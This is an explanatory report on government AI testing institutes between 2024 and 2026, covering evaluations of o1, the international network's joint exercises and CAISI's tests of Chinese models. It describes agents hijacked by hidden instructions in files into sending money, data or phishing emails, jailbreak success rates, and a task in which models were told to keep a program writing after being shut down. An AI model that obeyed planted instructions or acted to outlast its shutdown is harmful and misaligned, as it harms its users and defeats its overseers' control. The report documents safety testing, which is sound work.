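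The institutes tested three areas this time (hacking, biology and software development) and did not report on safeguards. They tested an early version of o1 that lacked some of the protections planned for the public version. Having fewer protections can help in measuring capabilities, but this version also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Staff adapted their software to help the model recover from errors and ran all the tests. Some problems remained, so they made further corrections and ran all the tests again. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that a version better suited to using tools might well score higher, and made no claims about any other version.

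Ee and O'Brien had warned about this mismatch between the tested and released models, and here it may have been large. One set of AISI's tasks gave the model faulty tools and rewarded it for noticing the fault. o1 succeeded on 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. o1's known trouble with tools is a more likely explanation for this gap than a real drop in ability between the two models.

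### What a score of 45% meant

The most notable finding about o1 was that it scored 45% on Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from four "capture the flag" contests. In these contests, teams compete to break into deliberately vulnerable systems, each of which hides a "flag", usually a random string of characters. The model has to find and submit the flag to score, so a plausible description of an attack is not enough.

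For every challenge the US institute gave o1 a virtual computer with standard security tools and let it send up to 100 messages, each with one action. If the model had not submitted the flag by then, the attempt failed. The institute repeated every challenge ten times, which made 400 attempts, and counted a challenge as solved if at least one of the ten succeeded. By this measure o1 solved 18 of the 40:

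18 ÷ 40 = 45%

The best comparison model solved 14, or 35%.

Counting this way makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and can keep trying. But it doesn't show how reliably o1 solved each challenge. Three of the 18 challenges, all in cryptography, were solved only by o1. On one of them, "Permuted", it succeeded in all ten attempts, and the fastest human team in the original contest had needed 42 minutes. On "noisy-crc" it succeeded once in ten, yet both count as one solved challenge. Averaged over all attempts, o1's success rate was about 35%.

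Neither figure measures o1's chance of breaking into a real company, because real networks are larger and have defenders watching them. Even in the tests, no model solved any challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes, and the hardest had taken nearly 25 hours.

The score also depends on which challenges happen to be in the set. The institute expressed this as a standard error, which indicates how far the result might move if it had drawn 40 other challenges of the same kind. For a share p of N tasks, the formula it used works out as:

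√(p × (1 − p) ÷ (N − 1)) = √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.08

The new model solved 45% of the challenges, give or take 8 points, and the best comparison model solved 35%, give or take 7.6. These ranges overlap, but every model faced the same 40 challenges, so comparing the results challenge by challenge is more informative. The new model solved every challenge that the comparison model did, plus four more. If two equally good models differed on four challenges, one of them would solve all four by luck one time in eight, so this is decent evidence of an improvement but far from proof.

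The rest of the results gave less cause for concern. NIST concluded that o1 was largely on a par with the comparison models except in the cryptography challenges. On AISI's hacking tasks it did slightly worse than the upgraded Sonnet, though mostly within the margin of error. (One line of the technical report's summary gives o1 46% at apprentice level, but the detailed results and NIST's summary both have 36%.)

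In biology, the US institute tested whether multiple-choice questions overstate a model's ability, since a model can find the right answer by eliminating wrong options. It rewrote 200 of the DNA and protein questions so that the models had to supply the answer, and most scores fell. Many of o1's wrong answers were near misses, such as 380 where the correct length of a DNA fragment was 379. Such answers would be marked wrong even though a biologist might consider them close enough, so neither format measures practical ability very reliably.

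One group of AISI's software tasks is relevant to loss of control. The agent had to arrange for a program to keep writing a certain value to a file after someone shut the agent down, even if an opponent tried to stop it. In single attempts, o1 succeeded 11% of the time and the upgraded Sonnet 21%. The testers told the models to do this, so the figures measure skill, not whether either model would resist a shutdown unprompted.

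### Why national-security agencies joined

The US institute was a small body inside a standards agency. It had no nuclear weapons experts of its own, and little of the government's secret knowledge about how hostile states attack networks. On 20 November, the day after publishing the Sonnet results, it announced a taskforce to bring such people in, as described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its name was Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The institute chaired it, and the founding members were:

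- the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American ones
- ten national laboratories, together with the Department of Energy
- Homeland Security and CISA, the cybersecurity agency within that department
- the National Institutes of Health

The members would contribute experts and equipment, develop new tests, and conduct joint risk assessments and red-teaming. Their work would cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The institute presented the taskforce as a way to carry out a recent presidential memorandum on AI and national security.

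The agencies wanted early knowledge of tools that an enemy might use. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory cited national security concerns about AI as its reason for joining (PNNL, 2024). The institute gained expert judgement that it could not have hired quickly. In the o1 test, for example, specialists from the NSA and CISA read records of the model's hacking attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with biology. Someone who knows how real intrusions unfold can judge whether a clever answer would matter outside a contest, which can't be determined from a success rate.

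This is the best practical support for the British ministers' argument about classified knowledge, but it also meant less openness. The announcement promised joint assessments but no public reports, and part of the taskforce's purpose was to preserve America's lead in AI. Several members might also use the capabilities they test for. The NSA, for example, breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. An agency that could use a capability may not want every discovery fixed or published. The taskforce continued after the change of president two months later and by May 2026 included more than ten agencies.

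### Are the testers independent?

People who know how to get the best out of a frontier model often learned it at a frontier developer. Critics worry that testers hired from these companies will go easy on former colleagues, or on a firm they might want to return to. These testers might also favour one company over its competitors, which is a real concern when a report compares Anthropic's models with OpenAI's.

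Selling shares, as Hogarth had agreed to do in Britain, removes a direct financial interest but not old loyalties. Barring anyone who had worked for a developer from the institutes would go further, but it would also exclude many of the people best qualified to run the tests.

The two reports from 2024 show little sign of favouritism. Both institutes reported publicly that Anthropic's safeguards had failed, an unfavourable finding for a company that promotes itself on safety. They worked separately and for different governments, so a biased tester at one could not easily have shaped the other's results. The US institute relied mainly on public task sets such as Cybench, which anyone can run on the released models to check the scores. Readers cannot do the same for AISI's private challenges and unpublished biology findings, so they have to trust its staff.

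The companies' control over access to their models was probably a greater threat to the institutes' independence than where the testers used to work. Under the 2024 agreements, a company could stop providing models at any time, so an institute that embarrassed its partners too often might have had nothing to test, even if it had hired only academics.

Pressure can also come from the government. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked staff of the American centre, by then called CAISSI and formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to an office of the White House. A president who wants a company to succeed or suffer is likely to have more influence over a test result than a tester's old friendships. Rules on shareholdings are worth having, but they address the easiest part of the problem, and a legal right of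 access and a duty to publish would do more.

### Does a test without a veto change anything?

Neither institute could have stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from releasing its model, and NIST mentions no change that either company made in response to the two tests in its accounts of them. Anthropic had the institutes' initial findings before it released the upgraded Sonnet. According to the published results, jailbreaks that anyone could find got past the safeguards tested, but Anthropic still released the model on 22 October. A sceptic could fairly conclude that the companies allowed the tests as a courtesy to the government and then ignored the results.

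The institutes reported that other models already on sale had the same weakness, so holding this one back would have done little for public safety. The capability tests found no large jump in dangerous capabilities, so nobody had much reason to delay either release. The two cases therefore show only that the institutes could get access to a model, test it and report to its developer before the launch, not what a company would have done with an alarming result.

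A veto would also have needed a rule for when to use it, and nobody had one in 2024. The institutes set no score at which a model would become too dangerous to release. Any such threshold would have been easy to dispute in court, because the main hacking test had a standard error of 8 points and a score could change by 10 points between two versions of the same exercise. The testers' caution about their own results is a reason not to have given them more power, at least at that stage.

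The tests taught the institutes that a biology score means little unless the model has suitable tools, that multiple-choice questions can exaggerate what a model knows, and that they had too few hard challenges to find the upper limit of a stronger model's abilities. US AISI and UK AISI admitted that there had not been enough time to establish that limit for o1. Longer access would have helped, and the companies could have granted it without giving anyone a veto.

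## The later summits and the network of institutes (2024 to 2026)

Only the American and British institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Other governments also tried to influence how companies handle dangerous models, through three international summits after Bletchley and, from November 2024, a network of public institutes that ran joint tests.

### Seoul: a promise to set thresholds

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, largely by video link. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, describes two agreements between governments that bear on testing. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to set up a network of AI safety institutes, and 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose severe risks. The UK government's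 *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the example of models that help build biological and chemical weapons, and *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* adds models that can evade human oversight. China had supported the Bletchley declaration and sent representatives to Seoul, but it did not sign.

Sixteen companies signed a separate text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would explain how the company measures severe risks, at what threshold it considers them intolerable, and what it will do if a model approaches that threshold.

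The Seoul text went further than the White House commitments of July 2023, which required red-teaming but did not tie the results to any decision about release. It made that connection but let each company choose its own thresholds. The text added little on government testing. A company might consider evaluations by its home government, among other outsiders, but no government gained a right to run one. Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would have to follow.

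### How many companies published

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks the frameworks. By December 2025, four more companies had signed, bringing the total to 20, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the other eight.

| What the company has published | Signatories |
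|---|---|
| A framework with capability thresholds | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
| A framework without them | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

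Nine of the 20 signatories had published thresholds of the kind METR looks for. They include the leading American developers, whose models matter most for severe risks. All three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) are in the bottom row, as is Mistral, the best-known European developer. Some of the frameworks also leave out the promise to hold back a dangerous model. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and for halting development in eight.

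A typical threshold describes what a model would enable someone to do. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A government institute can supply evidence about how much a model helps, but the company decides how much help is meaningful.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, scored all 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which was the central promise made in Seoul. Under many frameworks, a company "may consider" a serious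 step such as a pause. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could slip across the whole industry at once.

The standard is strict, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their rules, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median, so most of the companies could have promised much more just by adopting what others had already written.

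### Paris and New Delhi

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that safety would reportedly be only one of five topics. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce about €109 billion of investment in AI in France.

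About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain, whose institutes had done the most advanced government testing, did not sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The statement did not include the shared risk thresholds that 27 countries had agreed to work on in Seoul, or any new commitment to test models before release. The companies' deadline for publishing frameworks also passed, and those that missed it faced no penalty.

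India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including China and, this time, the United States and Britain. The declaration is voluntary and deals mainly with access to AI and its economic and social benefits. Some frontier developers and Indian companies made a separate voluntary commitment to improve evaluations in more languages and local settings. This was the summit's most concrete addition on testing, though it concerned how well models serve different populations more than whether they are dangerous. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

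Critics complain that the series drifted from safety to investment, and the summit texts support them. In Seoul, governments discussed the point at which a model becomes too dangerous. Two summits later, the list of signatories was much longer, but they still had no shared threshold. Before Paris, CSIS had seen some merit in the change, arguing that "safety for trust, adoption, and innovation" was easier to sell to politicians than warnings of doom. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) suggested that a broader agenda could also attract developing countries that care more about health, education and farming. The change does seem to have helped attendance, but the work on testing moved to the institutes.

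### The network and its first exercise

The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which was the first chair. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement in Seoul but did not become members, while Kenya became a member without having signed it.

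The members agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility. They also announced more than $11 million for research on reducing the harm from AI-generated images, audio and other synthetic content, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch. The money was not for testing whether frontier models could help with weapons or hacking.

The network faced doubts from the start. In *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) pointed to questions about the American institute's future and signs that Britain was backing away from requiring developers to submit models for testing.

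The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already led a pilot test that autumn. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, public tests of school mathematics, reading comprehension and knowledge in 14 languages. The members knew that the tests were too easy for current models, but they wanted to find out whether three institutes would get the same score when they gave the same model the same test.

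Singapore's first result on the mathematics test was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States. Staff compared code and transcripts and traced the gaps to two settings: how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and how much text the model could write while reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

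The reading test produced a larger gap, and this one was not a mistake. It used a measure called F1, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The British institute gave the model basic instructions, and it scored 73.3. The Singaporean institute added four worked examples, and the model scored 77.5. The American institute wrote detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. The 9.4-point difference between the British and American scores came entirely from how the testers set up the test, and it is nearly as large as o1's lead on Cybench. An institute therefore learns little from another's score unless it knows how that score was obtained.

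### Ten languages

Members presented the second exercise in Paris in February 2025, during the week of the summit. They wanted to know whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The members translated 699 English prompts, which covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests, another AI model graded the answers, and native speakers checked the grades.

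Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In several languages, including Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, a model would open with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions anyway. A grader that looked only for a warning or an apology would miss this.

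The main lesson about method was that translating the test prompts is not enough. An English name or an American reference left in a Telugu prompt makes the request less natural, so the test may not measure how the model treats a Telugu speaker. Vij and colleagues reported results from a single run in each language, with few human reviewers, so small differences between languages are not reliable.

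### Agents

The third and largest exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. The United States did not take part, although the British-led half used the American centre's version of Cybench.

Singapore led the other half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Testers gave two models 158 tasks in nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking software. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. A third group contained an accidental trap, such as a password in messages the agent was supposed to post. Two other models, and then humans, graded the agents' actions.

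*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the better agent passed only 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and the other 23%. Even the worst category in the earlier language exercise had higher pass rates than the best ones here, but the two exercises used different models and tasks and defined a "pass" differently. Here, an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or, on some of the tasks with an accidental trap, if it mishandled its tools, so the pass rate measures competence as well as safety.

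Test scores alone can also make an incompetent model look safe. Canada's team found that one model leaked less sensitive information in Farsi than in English. The team thought this was because, in Farsi, the model was worse at following the attacker's hidden instructions and often failed to operate the tools. They expected the model to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

The AI graders were not good enough to replace people. One disagreed with the human verdict in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both graders were generally too lenient. For example, a grader might pass an agent that had started committing a crime and then stopped to ask a question.

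In the British-led half, the institutes of Britain, Australia and the EU tested two openly released models on hacking challenges, changing one setting at a time. Doubling the text that a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test mattered more. The instructions for one task gave the wrong file name, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this caused four of the agent's ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The agents could still have solved these tasks by another route, but Seah and colleagues warned that the faults may have made the models look weaker than they were, which is a dangerous error in a safety test.

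### A network without "safety" in its name

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus on long-term priorities, while MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported in its headline that the network had been "renamed without 'safety'". The new name describes the three exercises better than the old one did. It also made membership easier to reconcile with the views of the American administration, which had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

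All ten members were still listed when the network met in Seoul in July 2026, and they had just completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep records. Much of it is based directly on problems in the joint exercises. The members plan to write more guidance, particularly on agents.

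Joint testing by the full network seems to have slowed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) found no published exercise after the one on agents. Smaller groups have continued testing. For example, Singapore and South Korea followed up the leakage results by jointly testing agents on 12 routine office tasks, such as setting up a new employee (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026). The test involved no attacker, because the earlier exercise had shown that agents could mishandle private data without one.

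### Who can test what

The institutes outside Britain and the United States differ considerably. The budgets in the table date from 2024, when most of the institutes were only months old.

| Institute | Host and main work | Known funding | Part in the joint exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | A government technology agency; evaluations and standards | Not clear | Ran the Japanese tests independently in the second exercise |
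| Singapore | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University; research and testing tools | $37 million to set up the centre in 2022 | Led or co-led all three and ran the models |
| South Korea | A state-funded research institute; agents and synthetic content | $1.8 million a year for four years for synthetic content alone | Ran its own variations of the agent tests |
| Canada | A government institute; evaluations | C$50 million over an unstated period | Translated, graded and analysed; no record of running a model |
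| India | Universities and research bodies coordinated by the government, announced in January 2025 | Not clear | None; not a member |

CSIS estimated in 2024 that most members of the network had annual budgets of about $10 million, compared with about $65 million for Britain's AISI. It also estimated that the established institutes had 20 to 30 staff each. Only the EU's AI Office also had regulatory powers.

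None of the published joint exercises tested an unreleased model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, so an institute may have access that outsiders don't know about. But the joint exercises give no sign that Japan, Singapore, South Korea or Canada had early access comparable to what OpenAI and Anthropic gave the American and British institutes in 2024. Funding explains only part of this difference. The US institute was also running on about $10 million when it signed its agreements, but it belonged to the government of the country where both companies are based.

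Even within the joint exercises, some members did much less of the testing than others. Adan and colleagues traced each institute's work and found that the leaders always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, but the leaders ran and scored them. Canada, a rich country, had a similar role, so poverty does not explain the pattern. The records don't show whether either country wanted to do more. The arrangement still had a drawback, because the automatic graders did worst in languages such as Kiswahili, whose speakers had the least control over how the graders worked.

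China is not a member of the network. In 2024 several Chinese organisations formed a Chinese AI Safety Network, but Araujo and colleagues found few links to the government and could not tell whether its listed projects were its own. Around the time of the Paris summit, a more prominent coalition of Chinese universities, laboratories and state-linked institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. They presented it as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes, though it is not a single government testing body. Chinese developers have also made domestic safety commitments that mirror the Seoul ones, according to a Carnegie Endowment article listed by METR. The network's members can download and test the many Chinese models with public weights, but they have no joint procedure with China for testing unreleased models.

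### Were shared methods enough?

Most members of the network have never been shown to test a frontier model before release, and its exercises used older or easily available models. Critics can fairly raise both points, but the members answer that they had a different aim. In their mission statement, they planned to work towards "common best practices for testing advanced AI systems" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), and the reports on all three exercises put method ahead of results. Publicly available models suited that aim because every member could use them without a company's permission and compare results openly.

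The answer is convincing as far as the exercises go. Three of the leading institutes could not agree on a school mathematics score until they had read each other's code, so they were unlikely to agree on whether a model was dangerous. Under the mission statement, members also planned to share results from their own national evaluations "as appropriate", but there is little public evidence that this has become routine beyond Britain and the United States. Without shared results, governments such as Kenya's or Canada's may know how to interpret tests of unreleased models but have no access to the findings.

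## The change from safety to security (2025)

The British and American institutes, the two leading members of the international network, both dropped "safety" from their names in the first half of 2025. The network itself kept the word for longer. Both governments also redefined which risks their testers should study, and the American centre began measuring how far Chinese models lag behind American ones.

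### Britain sets bias aside

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, days after Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. He wanted it to concentrate on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

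One clear addition was a criminal misuse team, which would do research with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on subjects including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month the government had announced plans to outlaw possessing AI tools optimised for making such images. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

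The AI Security Institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said in a written ministerial statement on 24 February, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Other parts of the department would deal with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination by AI systems.

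Kyle's "always" fits what the institute had published better than what ministers had asked it to do. In its founding paper of 2023, the government had asked the institute to evaluate bias, and eWeek called the new remit a significant departure from the original one. But the first results that AISI published, in May 2024, contained nothing on bias. AISI did not drop social questions completely. In 2026 its website featured its research in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people.

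Kyle also kept the risk of losing control of AI within the institute's remit. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited Bengio's international safety report on the possibility of danger from the models themselves as well as from misuse. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". He also wrote that the change matched "public expectations" of such a body, but offered no evidence of what the public expected.

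### The American institute becomes CAISI

Trump repealed Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, ending the companies' duty to report their test results. The repeal left the US AI Safety Institute and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in place, but the institute's future was in doubt for months.

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). Innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", he said, but CAISI would ensure that their systems remained secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, found this language somewhat contradictory. The complaint was also strange because the institute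 had no power to regulate or censor anyone.

Lutnick kept the centre inside NIST and made it industry's main government contact for testing. CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its newer tasks were to compare American systems with those of adversaries, follow the spread of foreign models, look for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger can set off) and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

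Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July. According to CAISI, the plan directed it to research Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them. The plan's other tasks for the centre (assessing foreign capabilities, adoption, competition, security flaws and foreign influence) were largely those Lutnick had listed in June.

### The mandates compared

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
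| Risks named or tested before 2025 | Weapons, hacking, effects on society, weak safeguards, loss of control | Biology, hacking, AI that speeds up AI development; nuclear, chemical and military risks through the TRAINS taskforce |
| Risks named in 2025 | Weapons, hacking, fraud, child sexual abuse, dangers from the models themselves | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, backdoors, foreign influence |
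| Dropped or no longer named | Bias (dropped) | Synthetic content and loss of control (not named) |
| Other new work | Research with the Home Office on crime | Tracking competition and foreign adoption; opposing foreign regulation |
| Methods kept | Voluntary access, capability and safeguard tests, joint work with the US | Voluntary agreements, capability and safeguard tests, work with other agencies |

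Britain mostly narrowed its institute's official remit to the work its staff were already doing. The American change was larger because an institute that tested products for danger now also had to report on who was ahead in a commercial competition and defend American companies abroad. The word "demonstrable" could also exclude risks like loss of control, which are hard to demonstrate before they happen, although Lutnick's use of "such as" allowed for them.

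The institutes' testing methods changed much less than their mandates. CAISI still used Cybench, the set of hacking challenges the US institute had used to test o1, and in 2026 it ran agent tests with Inspect, the software AISI had released two years earlier.

### CAISI tests DeepSeek

CAISI published its first evaluation under the Action Plan on 30 September 2025. It covered three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models: R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them with four American models, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Staff used 19 sets of tests, some public and some private, and ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, not on the company's own service.

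The main results below come from CAISI's summary and from accounts of the full report in Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* and TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges solved | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| Real software faults fixed (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% (V3.1) | 63–67% (GPT-5 and Opus 4) |
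| Overtly malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Agents hijacked into sending phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (GPT-5) |
| Answers repeating misleading Chinese state narratives | 5% in English, 12% in Chinese (V3.1) | 2–3% |

Lutnick said of the results that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The report itself used the phrase "adversary AI", as the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) noted.

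The test scores support the narrower claim that the best American model was better than the best DeepSeek model. Only one American model in the comparison, gpt-oss, had downloadable weights. In figures that CAISI (2025) published that December, V3.1 scored higher than gpt-oss on six of eight sets of tests, and gpt-oss led only on the two about hacking. Judging by ability alone, a company that wanted to run a model on its own computers could reasonably have preferred DeepSeek.

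CAISI also reported that DeepSeek was more expensive to use, because one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Cybernews objected that CAISI had compared the very large V3.1 only with the relatively small GPT-5-mini. CAISI chose GPT-5-mini because the two models performed about equally well, which is a fair basis for comparing costs. But the result doesn't show that American models in general cost less.

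The jailbreak result partly compares different kinds of thing, because a company that serves a model through its own website can add filters that someone who downloads the weights doesn't get. CAISI later acknowledged, in its report on another Chinese model, that tests of the developers' own services might give different results. The raw weights are still the right thing to test for misuse, since a criminal would choose the version without filters.

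CAISI's December evaluation covered Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model was the most capable from China at the time, but it solved 40% of the Cybench challenges, no more than DeepSeek V3.1. Its answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

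### How CAISI calculates "eight months behind"

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. To combine results from many tests, its staff used a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

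A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. CAISI then puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, which gives

10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

So on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance. To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI looked for an American model with similar ability and found GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

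The estimated gap between V4 Pro and American models depends heavily on which tests are included. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models only two months older. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on, so its estimate deserves more trust than DeepSeek's. However, CAISI's estimate still averages results from very different subjects. V4 Pro nearly matched the leading models in mathematics but solved 44% of a private programming test on which GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

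The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. The article read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, and pointed out that the gap had stayed roughly constant on an independent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Lutnick's remarks make the suspicion of a political motive reasonable, but CAISI also published results that did not help American companies. It found V4 Pro cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven sets of tests, reversing its finding from the previous September.

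CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) also reported mixed results. Publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software but had no openly malicious purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

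### Anyone can test the weights, but nobody can recall them

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, modify and privately run them. This makes them much easier to test. CAISI, AISI and several private groups all tested Z.ai's models in 2026 without needing a voluntary agreement. They could also publish the models' names and worst results without fear of losing access.

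A bad test result comes too late once a model's weights are public. The developer of a closed model, which users can reach only through the company's own systems, can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that a developer who publishes the weights gives up these options permanently. Users can remove the refusal training and pass on copies that nobody monitors. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that stripping the safeguards from one such model costs a few thousand dollars. They added that companies can rename a downloaded model and build it into other products, which makes its origin hard to trace.

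AISI also described benefits of open-weight models. A hospital or bank can use one without sending its data to a developer, no supplier can change or withdraw it, and some safety research requires access to the weights. A general ban would remove these benefits, and a British or American ban would not stop a Chinese company from publishing such models.

Testing before the weights come out is therefore worth more for an open model than for a closed one, but there can be very little time for it. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the leading American models in a test of building web pages and other user interfaces. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reported much less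 alarming results on hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying. The institutes warned defenders four days before the planned release but had no way to delay it.

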